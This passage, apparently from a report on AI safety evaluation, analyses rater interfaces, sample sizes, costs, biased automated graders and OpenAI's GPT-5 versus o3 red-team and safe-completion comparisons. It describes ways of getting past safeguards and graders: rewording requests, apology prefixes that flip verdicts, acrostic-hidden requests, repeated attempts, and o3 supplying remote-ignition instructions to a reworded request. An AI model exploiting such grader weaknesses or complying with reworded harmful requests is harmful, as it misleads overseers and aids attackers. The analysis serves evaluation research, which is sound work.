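More detailed evidence comes from machine translation. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators highlighted errors in translated news, assigned each one a category such as accuracy or style, and called it major or minor. They did this with one translation on the screen and, separately, with two translations of the same text side by side. The same three people marked each translation both ways.

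| One translation → two side by side | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the better translation (alpha) | 0.218 → 0.251 | 0.235 → 0.359 |
| Shared errors marked in both translations | 27% → 68% | 45% → 79% |
| Major accuracy errors marked | 2,120 → 3,027 | 1,652 → 1,695 |
| All errors marked | 13,275 → 9,779 | 9,977 → 9,457 |

Agreement rose in both languages but stayed low. Consistency improved more. It measures how often a translator who marks an error in one translation also marks it where the same words appear in the other. The paper's summary gives the average improvement as 38.5%, but the detailed results show a rise of about 38 percentage points. Some of this rise is unsurprising, because a translator who marks a wrong word on the left can see the same word on the right. The calculation also leaves out errors the translator missed in both translations.

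Side-by-side marking also helped translators find subtle errors, at least in translations from Chinese. They marked 43% more major accuracy errors. They had previously classed some of these as problems of terminology or style, but a check of 50 passages found many that they had not marked before. Over the same texts, the total number of errors marked fell by about a quarter, mainly because translators marked fewer minor faults of style and fluency. They seem to have shifted their attention from minor faults to serious errors. That shift would be useful in safety grading, but it did not happen with German.

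The translators marked the single translations in 2023 and the side-by-side pairs in 2024. Their consistency across translations they never saw together also rose, by 19.5 points. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing pairs sharpened the translators' standards in general. An extra year of practice could have had the same effect, in which case the side-by-side display accounts for less of the 38-point gain.

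Marking errors in pairs of translations took about 20% more time per translation than marking them one at a time. Choosing the better translation without marking errors took about 60% less, with an alpha of about 0.24 in both languages. That makes it a strong option for a team that needs only a ranking, but it leaves no record of the errors.

### Why translation may suit the method

Two translations of a paragraph usually make the same points in the same order, because the source text determines what they should contain, so their differences are easy to line up. But two good answers to a question about insomnia may share almost no claims if one explains sleep habits and the other lists reasons to see a doctor. Linking their claims then leaves almost everything unmatched, and the rater still has to read two separate lists.

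Even among translations, consistency rose by about 40 points for pairs with similar wording, but by only 31 points for less similar pairs translated from Chinese and 27 for those translated into German. A project that deliberately selects very different pairs may therefore gain less from showing raters where the answers differ.

Professional translators also share training and a detailed list of error types. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked four annotators to highlight passages they liked or disliked in pairs of long assistant answers. The annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better (kappa 0.47) but hardly at all on the exact passages. The instructions did not require them to mark every fault, so they may not have objected to one another's marks, but a safety team could not assume that an unmarked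 passage was safe.

A source text can also help software point out errors. Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat (2023), in *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting*, highlighted phrases whose meaning differed between a text and its translation. In two small experiments, this raised kappa from 0.51 to 0.66 for English and French and from 0.33 to 0.52 for English and Spanish. In a third, readers caught more translations with a reversed meaning, such as "harms" in place of "benefits". Unlike DxHF, which compares two answers only with each other, these highlights compare a translation with its source, so they could reveal a fault that two rival translations share.

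### What raters may miss

In the camping stove example, both answers approve burning a stove indoors, which can kill even with the doors open. The claims that contain this error are linked in the first row of the table, which suggests that they differ little. The missing warning about carbon monoxide has no row. A rater who looks mainly at the unmatched claims will correctly prefer A but may never consider that A is dangerous too.

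Much of the danger in an answer can come from advice it leaves out. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Individual systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of those errors were omissions. The study graded answers one at a time, so it does not show how often two answers leave out the same advice.

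Splitting an answer into claims can also change its meaning. The table dropped "Yes" from both answers, which turned permission to use the stove into a statement about how well it heats. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes adds or changes words, but judge that this made no significant difference to the comparison. They don't report how many changes there were. DxHF also sends GPT-4o one sentence at a time. If an answer describes a stove and continues "Never do this indoors", the second sentence makes little sense as a separate claim.

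*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) discusses the same problem in fact-checking. A program might extract the claim that a guest "supports government regulations" from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. Without that context, a fact-checker could find the guest opposing regulation of something else and wrongly call the claim false. One of the methods the paper compares does not count commands as claims. "Never use a camping stove indoors" is a command, so a developer who borrowed that method could filter out the most important sentence. DxHF is less prone to this because its instructions to GPT-4o include an example in which the steps of a recipe count as claims.

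The relevance scores create another risk because they measure how well a claim answers the question, not how much harm it could prevent. The person with the stove asked about heat, so a warning about gas could get a low score and appear in pale grey.

A reply can do harm through its tone and emphasis even when every claim in it is true. For example, if someone believes that the neighbours are poisoning them, a reply made up of true statements about poisons can still strengthen the belief. Shi and colleagues say that their design is poorly suited to judging coherence, tone or style, and one of their participants warned that analysing the claims can mislead a rater who does not also read the whole text. Some of Briakou and colleagues' participants similarly worried that relying on highlights would make them less alert to errors elsewhere. Neither study tested whether these problems occurred.

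### Adding an absolute rating

The simplest remedy is to have raters score the safety of each full answer as well as choose between the two. A rater could then mark both answers about the stove as unsafe and still prefer A. The extra score need not add much time. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two answers and 455 seconds when they also highlighted passages and gave reasons. That was only 9% longer, probably because they spent most of the time reading carefully.

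Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested a similar combination on translations from English to Japanese. Professional translators saw one to four translations at once, marked the errors in each and scored each from 0 to 100, using written descriptions of what the scores mean. They could also mark where a translation had left something out. With three translations on the screen instead of one, the time per translated paragraph fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average difference between two translators' scores fell from 20 points to 17.

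However, the translators also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per paragraph instead of 1.9, and gave higher scores. The average score across the ten translation systems was about 73 when a translation appeared alone and 77 when it appeared with two others. Appearing with better translations lowered a score by about half a point, so contrast with them does not explain the rise. Each translator saw a given document in only one format, so part of the rise could come from differences in which translators rated which documents. If raters were similarly lenient on a safety scale, fewer answers would fall below the threshold, even though the answers had not changed. Collecting the absolute rating first, from the full text, before the rater sees the second answer or any list of claims, would be safer.

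An absolute rating lets raters record a failure that both answers share, but only if they notice it. A rater who has never heard of carbon monoxide poisoning could rate both answers as safe. For topics with known dangers, a developer could list the points that a safe answer must include, much as *First, do NOHARM* uses physician-written lists of appropriate and inappropriate actions for each case. DxHF could then link the claims in each answer to that list as well as to each other. The list would serve the same purpose as the source text in translation, and a missing warning about carbon monoxide would appear as an unmatched item for both answers.

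## Choosing which pairs to judge, and the cost of human grading

A better interface can make each judgement more reliable, but a team still has to decide how many judgements to pay for and which answers to have judged. Detecting small differences between models or rare dangerous answers takes many judgements. Researchers have tried to reduce the cost by selecting the most informative pairs, and many teams now replace most of their raters with automated graders.

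### How many judgements a result takes

Suppose raters would prefer assistant A to assistant B in 55% of all possible comparisons. To tell this from an even split, a team might accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Those choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal curve, and the number of comparisons is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (0.55 − 0.50)² = 784

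or about 780. The 0.25 is the variance of a single vote between evenly matched assistants. Because the formula squares the gap, halving the gap quadruples the work. A win rate of 60% takes about 200 comparisons to detect, and one of 51% takes nearly 20,000.

The comparisons also have to be independent. Ten people judging the same pair tend to vote alike, so their votes carry less information than ten votes on different pairs. If the correlation between votes on a pair is 0.3, ten votes carry as much information as about 2.7 independent votes, and the team would need about 2,900 votes instead of 780.

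*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a similar formula. For a 90% chance of detecting a difference, a study needs 2.63 divided by the square of the gap between the win rate and 50%, or about 1,050 comparisons for a 55% win rate. In data from Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, 17.6% of the model pairs with at least 200 clear votes were within 10 percentage points of an even split. Pairs that close need about 260 comparisons or more, so an inconclusive result often means that the study was too small to find a difference.

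Lee suggests first estimating the gap with a pilot of 30 to 100 votes. I would treat that estimate as very rough. If A wins 56% of 50 votes, the 95% margin of error is about 14 points either way, so the full study might need fewer than 100 votes or many thousands.

Cohere uses 800 samples, close to the 780 calculated above, and about 65 annotators for a full pairwise evaluation. But the samples cover three subsets of prompts, and if these are equal in size, each can reliably detect only a win rate of about 59% or more. The annotators also score each answer from 1 to 5 and can label common faults before they choose, so the data can show a failure that both answers share.

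Showing that dangerous answers are rare takes a different calculation. If an assistant fails with probability p, the chance that n random answers contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. A team that grades 3,000 random answers and finds no failures can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 answers, and a single confirmed failure among them would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, an assistant that gives a million answers a day would still give about 100 dangerous ones.

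This bound holds only if raters recognise every failure. If they miss half, the bound doubles to 6/n. The answers must also be a random sample from the use that the team cares about, so the team would learn little about medical advice from 30,000 harmless homework questions.

### What the judgements cost

Participants in the DxHF trial received £6 for ten comparisons. At that rate, 780 comparisons cost £468. If grading one answer takes as long as comparing two, grading 30,000 answers would cost £18,000 with one rater each, or £54,000 with three. These figures leave out recruitment fees and staff time, which can cost much more than the raters' pay. Anthropic's red-team project, for example, cost at least ten times what its crowdworkers earned.

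Specialists cost far more. Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI laboratories, advertises $110 to $250 an hour for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report from 2026. The average AI trainer earns $31 an hour. Some advertised rates are higher. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, citing Bloomberg, reports $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys. Workers don't always receive the advertised rates, so these figures are only a rough basis for a budget.

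The DxHF payment works out to three minutes per comparison. If doctors worked at that speed, 780 comparisons would cost $4,290 to $9,750, and 30,000 ratings would cost $165,000 to $375,000. Ten minutes per answer, which seems more realistic for checking a dose or a drug interaction, would raise the cost of the 30,000 ratings to between $550,000 and $1.25 million.

### Judging the most dissimilar pairs first

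An early method for saving judgements puts the pairs most likely to produce a clear winner at the front of the queue. Boubdir and colleagues had two models answer the same prompts and recorded the probability that each model gave to every token (a word or part of a word) in its own answer. They then calculated a dissimilarity score for each pair, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p_A × log(p_A / p_B)

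Here p_A and p_B are the two models' probabilities at the same position in their answers, scaled so that each answer's probabilities add up to 1. Raters judge the pairs with the highest scores first and stop when the budget runs out. The researchers also tested a related score, cross-entropy.

The test used up to 500 prompts and models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Among the top fifth of pairs, ties fell by 54.6% relative to random order when both models were versions of Flan-T5, and by 22.4% when both were versions of Dolly. When Flan-T5 was compared with Dolly, cross-entropy reduced ties by only about 10%, and KL divergence slightly increased them.

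Halving the ties can reduce the cost by much less than half. Suppose 40% of random pairs end in a tie and a team wants 780 clear votes. The team needs 1,300 comparisons if it judges pairs in random order. If the method cuts ties by 54.6%, to about 18% of pairs, the team needs about 950, a saving of 27%.

The score is also a crude measure of how answers differ. It compares the models' confidence at each position, so two answers with opposite advice can get a low score if both models wrote them with similar confidence. Calculating it requires token probabilities, which rules out models whose developers withhold them.

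Boubdir and colleagues report that their order reached the same ranking as the full data with 20–30% of the judgements. But the smaller of the two Dolly models led the other by less than 6 Elo points in the full data, equivalent to a win rate of about 51%. With so few prompts, the full-data ranking of these two models could itself be due to chance.

A more serious problem is that judging only the most dissimilar pairs can bias the win rate. Suppose two assistants, A and B, answer 1,000 prompts. A wins 70% of the 200 most dissimilar pairs, and the other 800 split evenly. A's overall win rate is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 50% = 54%, but a team that judged only the top 200 would report 70%. The bias can even reverse the result. If A won 60% of the dissimilar pairs but only 47% of the others, it would lose overall with 49.6%.

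A team can correct this by judging random samples from both groups and weighting the results by the groups' sizes, though this reduces the savings. Boubdir and colleagues acknowledge that their order over-represents pronounced differences and recommend using it to set priorities without discarding the remaining pairs. For safety, the pairs ranked last may matter most, because two similar answers can leave out the same warning.

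### Grouping pairs by how their answers differ

A year later, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Efficient Model Selection for Text Generation*, proposed a method called DiffUse that aims to cover the different ways in which two models diverge. It has five steps:

1. Both models answer every prompt in the test set.
2. A program converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
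3. It subtracts one model's vector from the other's, which gives a difference vector for each prompt.
4. It groups similar difference vectors into as many clusters as the team can afford judgements.
5. A rater judges the pair nearest the centre of each cluster, and the model with the most wins is the overall winner.

Suppose one model tends to add legal disclaimers and the other tends to give shorter answers to medical questions. Pairs that differ in disclaimers should fall into one cluster and pairs that differ in the length of medical answers into another, so the rater sees an example of each without judging dozens of near-duplicates.

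DiffUse identified the better model with up to 75% fewer judgements than random selection. The test covered 666 pairings of 37 models on summaries and question answering, but it used automatic scores that compare an answer with a reference text in place of human judgements. Human votes are noisier, so the savings could be smaller with human raters.

One version of the method adds clusters one at a time and stops when the result seems reliable enough. This is useful because a team rarely knows in advance how close two models are. The stopping rule is a heuristic and doesn't guarantee any limit on the chance of picking the wrong model.

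DiffUse also exaggerates the winner's lead. Most pairs of answers differ only slightly, so their difference vectors lie close together, and a single cluster often contains more than half of the pairs. Suppose 1,000 pairs form 50 clusters, one of which holds 500 pairs. That cluster gets one vote out of 50, so half the data determines only 2% of the result. The smaller clusters contain pairs with larger differences, which the stronger model is more likely to win. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues say this bias helps explain why the method finds the winner so quickly. Weighting each vote by cluster size would reduce the bias, but in this example half the result would then depend on one judgement.

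Choosing the pairs with the largest differences worked less well than clustering, probably because those pairs include odd cases that don't represent the rest. This is evidence against always judging the most different pairs first, although Boubdir and colleagues measured difference in another way.

Lee's later analysis of how to divide judgements among types of prompt gives another reason to expect modest savings. If all types reveal the difference between two models about equally well, no division does much better than matching each type's share of the test set. A short trial to find the most revealing types helps only when a few types contain most of the signal. Lee found little such concentration in Chatbot Arena or in MT-Bench, a smaller curated test, but did not test either of the two selection methods directly.

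DiffUse also rarely selects pairs in which both answers fail in the same way. When two answers omit the same warning and are otherwise alike, their difference vector is close to zero, so the pair falls into the largest cluster and a rater will probably never see it. Both methods are reasonable for choosing between two versions of a model, but a team that wants to know how often either version gives dangerous answers needs a random sample.

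### The six-method comparison

The format of the task also affects the cost. Popp and colleagues, at the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS, compared six methods on eight texts, one good and one bad from each of four models. Twenty people each used one of four scoring methods to judge honesty and comprehensibility, and all could also give written comments and spoken feedback. The researchers then projected how many people, paid €12 an hour, a proper comparison of the four models would need.

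| Method | Minutes per person | People needed | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point rating | 26 | 32 | €169 |
| Best and worst of four texts | 38 | 285 | €2,179 |
| Yes-or-no judgement | 33 | 382 | €2,492 |
| Pairwise comparison | 61 | 299 | €3,673 |

The five-point rating was the cheapest method. Pairwise comparison cost almost 22 times as much, but most of that gap is uncertain. A pairwise session took only 2.3 times as long, and the rest of the gap comes from the number of people needed, which the researchers projected from five raters per method. Their pairwise design was also unusually expensive because each person judged all 28 possible pairs. A team that fits a Bradley–Terry model can skip many of those pairs.

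Pairwise comparison was also the only method that changed the order of the models, swapping the middle two. The paper reports no correlation between the model rankings from pairwise comparison and those from choosing the best and worst texts, which is hard to reconcile with a single swap.

GPT-4 led every ranking of the models, but the best single text came from Luminous-Base under three methods and from Llama 2 under the yes-or-no method. GPT-4 won overall because its weaker text was better than the other models' weaker texts. A safety team should care about this consistency and would miss it by looking only at each model's best answer.

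The spoken feedback revealed problems that the scores did not. In the interviews, 45% of participants said they found it hard to judge whether a text was honest, partly because they could not know the intent behind it. People rarely used the written comment boxes without a reminder. A few supervised sessions before the main study would be a cheap way to check whether raters understand the question.

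### Automated graders as a cheap substitute

Automated graders can label tens of thousands of answers, but their mistakes don't necessarily average out. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 language models as graders on 2,303 pairs of answers to safety prompts. The models agreed with the majority of three trained people 62% to 71% of the time, and every model scored below 60% on self-harm.

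In one experiment, the researchers paired each answer with a copy that began with an apology. One copy apologised, said it could not respond, and then supplied the requested tweets promoting a conspiracy theory about aircraft trails. The two versions were equally safe, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic copies by 97 percentage points, while another model, Command R, favoured the originals by 49.

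The second experiment was closer to a real evaluation. Adding an apology to all of one model's answers shifted its win rate by up to 15 points, and swapping the order of the answers shifted it by up to 29. A 55% win rate could therefore come entirely from one model's habit of apologising, and judging 20,000 pairs instead of 780 would only make the team more confident in the wrong result. Showing each pair in both orders deals with the position effect, but the effect of apologies is harder to remove. A panel of three models with different biases was less easily swayed than most single graders, but apologies and position still affected its verdicts.

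These graders date from 2024 or earlier, and an apology may sway newer ones less. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) reports another weakness. Rewording the safety policy given to four graders, without changing its meaning, reversed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond those that change when a grader repeats the task.

Red-team attacks make grading harder because they can produce strange or garbled answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four graders with 6,642 human labels on such answers and found that the graders' accuracy was often close to chance. The sample was difficult because people labelled only answers that another grader had already flagged as harmful. It is good evidence of false alarms but can't show how many harmful answers that grader missed.

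Some attacks also try many versions of a request and keep any answer that a grader calls harmful. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, 100 independent attempts that all produce safe answers have a 63% chance of giving at least one false success.

Graders do much better when the categories are clear. In *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (2025), two people agreed on labels for 200 answers, and an automated grader matched 93.5% of those labels. The task was mainly to distinguish refusal from compliance, which is easier than deciding whether medical advice is safe.

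As with human raters, high overall agreement can hide disagreement about the rare unsafe answers. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), two automated graders labelled the same 400 answers and agreed on 90%. But of the 62 answers the first grader called unsafe, the second called 26 safe. Without human labels, nobody can tell which grader was right.

### What people still need to check

One way to divide the work is to let automated graders judge the answers they agree on and send the rest to people. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. It tested agents, AI systems that take actions such as deleting files or sending messages, at moments when the next action could do harm. Five automated graders labelled whether the agent had noticed the risk, what kind of action it took and whether the action was safe.

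The five graders' most common label matched the human label in 76.5% of 226 cases. When all five agreed, it matched in 97.7% of cases, so it must have matched much less often when they were split. If half of the 226 cases were unanimous, for example, the match rate in the other half would have been only about 55%. On the safety of the action alone, the graders matched 66 of 84 human labels (78.6%, 95% confidence interval 69% to 86%).

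Graders can all agree and still miss the same unsafe answers. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, tested seven graders on Chinese answers to disguised harmful requests. No grader was best at both catching unsafe answers and avoiding false alarms, and all seven were worse at catching unsafe answers when the request hid a message in the first characters of its lines (an acrostic). People therefore also need to check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, including the "safe" ones.

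Suppose a grader labels 30,000 answers and flags 300 of them. People check all 300 and confirm 200. They also check a random 3,000 of the 29,700 answers that passed and find six dangerous ones, which suggests about 59 among all that passed. The estimated failure rate is 259 out of 30,000, or 0.86%, after 3,300 human judgements. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes work by Angelopoulos and colleagues on how to divide a budget most cost-effectively between expensive, reliable raters and cheap, weaker ones.

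This saves people a lot of checking when failures are fairly common, but much less when the aim is to rule out rare ones. If people find no failures among the 3,000 answers that the grader passed, they can conclude only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 of the answers it passes are failures. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, they would again have to check about 30,000 answers.

A cheaper method is to measure how many dangerous answers the grader catches. If specialists collect 30 answers they know are dangerous and the grader flags all 30, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 10% on its miss rate. If the grader then labels 30,000 random answers and people find that every flag was a false alarm, the failure rate is probably below about 1 in 9,000. The confidence is a little under 95%, because the calculation combines two uncertain bounds.

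The 30 test answers must resemble failures in real use. A grader that catches 30 recipes for explosives may still miss a wrong dose of warfarin, so specialists need to collect new examples for each kind of harm. They also need to repeat the test when the assistant or the safety policy changes.

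## Two human comparisons of GPT-5 and o3

Language models graded most of the safety tests for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, but the company also had people compare it with o3, the model it replaced, in two projects. Both projects tested GPT-5 Thinking, the version that, like o3, reasons in writing before answering. In one, security professionals tried to get help planning violence from both models at once. In the other, reviewers judged how the two models answered real ChatGPT prompts about illegal or harmful activities. GPT-5 did better in both, but only the second project shows how often either model gave an unsafe answer.

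### The attack-planning red team

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes a team of 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement or security. They decided what to ask about topics such as weapons and the protection of sensitive sites. GPT-5 and o3 answered in parallel, with their names hidden. The testers compared the answers throughout each conversation and wrote a detailed assessment at the end. Unlike most of Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022, they had professional experience that could help them judge whether an answer would help an attacker.

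They judged GPT-5 safer 65.1% of the time (95% confidence interval: 63.7% to 66.5%). OpenAI attributes the result to the amount of detail in the answers and to a new kind of safety training, which the second project tested directly.

OpenAI had already used this design for earlier models. In the *o1 System Card* (2024), testers rated o1 safer than GPT-4o in 59.75% of conversations and less safe in 28.48%, with ties in the rest. Those figures cover only conversations in which a tester saw at least one unsafe answer.

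### The effect size

OpenAI calls GPT-5's lead large and gives an effect size of 0.61. The measure is Cohen's h, which expresses the distance between two proportions:

h = 2 × arcsin(√p₁) − 2 × arcsin(√p₂)

If p₁ and p₂ are the two models' shares of the wins, 0.651 and 0.349, h is 0.61. But o3's share is 1 minus GPT-5's, so this calculation counts the same lead twice. A more natural comparison is between GPT-5's share and an even split, the expected result if the testers had no preference. With p₂ = 0.5, h is 0.31, exactly half as large. Neither value is large by the rough guide of the statistician Jacob Cohen, in which 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

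The choice of baseline also affects comparisons between system cards. OpenAI reported an h of 0.319 for o1's lead over GPT-4o, which is almost exactly what the formula gives against an even split if each tie counts as half a win. GPT-5's lead over o3 is nearly equal to o1's lead over GPT-4o when both are measured the same way, but it looks twice as large in the published figures.

### The confidence interval

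An interval of 1.4 points either way is very narrow for a study with 25 testers. If every rating were independent, the number needed would be

n = 1.96² × 0.651 × 0.349 / 0.014² ≈ 4,450

or about 178 ratings per tester. OpenAI doesn't give the actual number, but this one is plausible. Its red-team projects for GPT-5 took more than 5,000 hours from over 400 people, an average of about 12 hours each. At that average, 178 ratings would mean one every four minutes. OpenAI therefore probably treated each rating as a separate piece of evidence.

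The ratings were not independent, however. A model that has started to help in a conversation may continue, so ratings of successive turns are linked. Ratings by the same tester are also linked, because testers may differ in whether they prefer a flat refusal or an explanation, and each has favourite topics.

Collecting more ratings from the same people doesn't solve the second problem. Even with unlimited ratings from each of the 25 testers, the standard error of the average would be the standard deviation of their individual win rates divided by 5, the square root of 25. The published interval implies a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the testers' win rates could have a standard deviation of at most 3.6 points. About two-thirds of the testers would have to fall between 61% and 69%.

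People who chose their own questions probably would not be that uniform. If the standard deviation between testers were 15 points, the interval would run from about 59% to 71%. It would include 50% only if the standard deviation reached about 37 points, which would require many testers to favour o3 consistently. GPT-5's lead is therefore very probably real, but its size is much less certain than the published interval suggests. The narrow interval would be reasonable for describing only these 25 people's views, but the purpose of a red team is to learn about other attackers.

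OpenAI says it normalised the ratings by conversation and user, but doesn't give a formula. It most likely gave each conversation, and then each tester, equal weight. If one tester gave 90 ratings and favoured GPT-5 in 80% of them, while another gave 10 and favoured it in 40%, GPT-5's raw win rate would be 76% and its normalised rate 60%. Equal weighting prevents a few prolific testers from deciding the result, which was a risk in Anthropic's project, where about 50 people produced most of the attacks.

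But the sample is still 25 people, even with equal weighting. To make the interval reflect differences between testers, OpenAI could have repeatedly resampled the testers, keeping each tester's ratings together, and recalculated the win rate each time.

### Attackers as raters

The testers also rated their own conversations, and an earlier experiment suggests that this matters. OpenAI (2025) reports in its system card for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, that three groups rated the same kind of attacks: the people who wrote them, other red teamers and an outside data-labelling company.

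| Raters | o3-mini over GPT-4o | o1 over GPT-4o | o3-mini over o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 73.3% ± 4.0 | 71.8% ± 2.8 | 51.9% ± 3.8 |
| Other red teamers | 83.1% ± 1.4 | 82.8% ± 1.3 | 50.4% ± 0.6 |
| Outside company | 82.4% ± 2.0 | 82.4% ± 2.1 | 49.9% ± 2.6 |

All three groups ranked GPT-4o last, but the gap between it and the newer models was about ten points smaller in the attackers' ratings. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. Outside raters may have relied more on refusal as a sign of safety, which would count against GPT-4o because it refused 34.2% of the requests, compared with 56% for o3-mini and 63.5% for o1. Attackers knew what they were looking for and may have noticed when a polite refusal still revealed some of it. If the same pattern held for GPT-5, outside raters would have put its win rate above 65.1%, though their figure wouldn't necessarily be more accurate.

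### Why "safer than o3" gives no failure rate

Testers could prefer GPT-5 in 65.1% of cases if both models refused nearly everything and GPT-5's refusals revealed slightly less. The same win rate could result if both models supplied dangerous plans and GPT-5 left out a few steps, although only the models in the first case would be fit to release.

The testers assessed whether their attempts had produced prohibited content and how useful that content would be for the attack they had in mind. OpenAI could have calculated a failure rate from these assessments, as the share of conversations that yielded useful help, but it published only the comparison.

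OpenAI's earlier system cards show that the two measures can give opposite results. o1 beat GPT-4o by about two to one in the pairwise test. But in a public contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, attackers obtained harmful text from o1 in 6% of attempts and from GPT-4o in about 3.5%. OpenAI found that o1 wrote longer and more detailed answers once someone had got past its refusals. A model that refuses more often but does more damage when it fails can win most comparisons and still be more dangerous in the worst cases.

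In a similar contest, attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time on o3-mini and 1.9% of the time on o1, although the pairwise raters' results put the two models level in the table. The contests show that a pairwise win rate can't be used in place of an attack success rate. They don't show that the pairwise raters were wrong, because the contests used automated grading, different attackers and a narrower set of topics.

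In OpenAI's second pairwise project, which covered biological weapons, people who held or were studying for a PhD judged GPT-5 safer than o3 in 60.0% of comparisons, with an interval from 53.2% to 66.9%. That width corresponds to only about 200 independent ratings, and the interval overlaps with the one for attack planning. The five-point difference between the two projects is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5's advantage was smaller in biology.

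In another project, testers worked with one model at a time and tried to obtain as much of the information on ten checklists as they could. The two models' scores were fairly similar, though o3 often revealed slightly more. Graders can therefore clearly prefer GPT-5 even when a determined attacker obtains only slightly less from it than from o3.

OpenAI also recorded results for GPT-5 alone. Nineteen specialists spent about 380 hours looking for ways around its safeguards and reported 46. OpenAI judged that three of the reports contained specific information of practical use for a weapon, and that a separate monitoring system would have blocked it. Gray Swan's contestants succeeded in 277 of 28,367 attempts, or about 1%. These figures are much more informative about the remaining danger than the finding that GPT-5 is "safer than o3", although they depend on how skilled the attackers were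 and how strictly OpenAI judged success.

### The safe-completions evaluation

The second human comparison tested the training method that OpenAI had credited for part of the red-team result. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI had trained o3 to answer a request fully if it judged the request acceptable and to refuse otherwise. This made o3 sensitive to wording. It gave complete technical instructions for igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance when the request sounded like an engineering problem, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

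GPT-5's training judges the answer instead of the request. One score, s, measures how well the answer complies with OpenAI's safety policy, and another, h, measures how helpful it is. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

reward = h × s

A complete set of dangerous instructions might have h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A safe answer that explains the general principles and suggests whom to consult might have h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to be as helpful as the policy allows. In response to the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 declined to give the specifications but pointed to safety standards and licensed professionals.

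To see whether people agreed that this was an improvement, Yuan and colleagues took a random sample of 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour. Some were innocent, some clearly malicious and some dual-use, meaning that the same information could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Three to five reviewers judged each pair of answers, which appeared side by side in random order without the models' names. They answered three questions:

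- **Safety:** How safe is each answer, from 0 (unsafe) through 1 (borderline unsafe) and 2 (borderline safe) to 3 (safe)? The instructions defined safety strictly as the risk of enabling harm. Yuan and colleagues counted a 2 or 3 as safe.
- **Helpfulness:** Which answer is more helpful, or do they tie?
- **Balance:** Which answer better combines being helpful with not facilitating harm? The instructions discouraged ties.

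Reviewers also explained their choices in writing. The format combines an absolute rating with two pairwise comparisons, which avoids the main weakness of the attack-planning study.

GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the researchers ran the same evaluation on a second pair of models, built for a controlled experiment. Both resembled o4-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, and had the same architecture and training, except that one received the new safety training and the other the older, refusal-based kind.

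| Measure | GPT-5 | o3 | New training | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share rated safe | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Average safety score (0–3) | 2.59 | 2.46 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Share of helpfulness wins | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.30 |

The reviewers judged about 10% of GPT-5's answers and 15% of o3's to be unsafe. These are actual failure rates, and they show that GPT-5 did better and that failures were still common on this sample. They don't apply to ordinary use, because every prompt concerned illicit behaviour.

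GPT-5 also received the lowest score half as often as o3. Among the experimental models, the new training made the lowest score a third less frequent. The improvement therefore extended beyond borderline answers.

The two failure rates don't show how often both models failed on the same prompt. In 100 pairs, GPT-5 would fail 10 times and o3 15 times, but the number of shared failures could be anywhere from 0 to 10. Yuan and colleagues don't report this overlap, though OpenAI has the data to calculate it because reviewers scored both answers. A large overlap would suggest that neither kind of training works on some requests.

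The helpfulness wins exclude ties, which made up the remaining 12% of comparisons between GPT-5 and o3. If each tie counted as half a win, GPT-5's win rate would be 62%. Reviewers could also reward an unsafe answer for being helpful. The automated grading in the same paper avoided this by measuring helpfulness only among answers rated safe.

Reviewers also much preferred the models with the new training overall. This is evidence of which model people would rather have, but it adds little about safety. The gap was 24 percentage points in helpfulness and 5 in safety, so a reviewer could easily prefer GPT-5 overall because it explained more.

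### How much of the improvement came from the training

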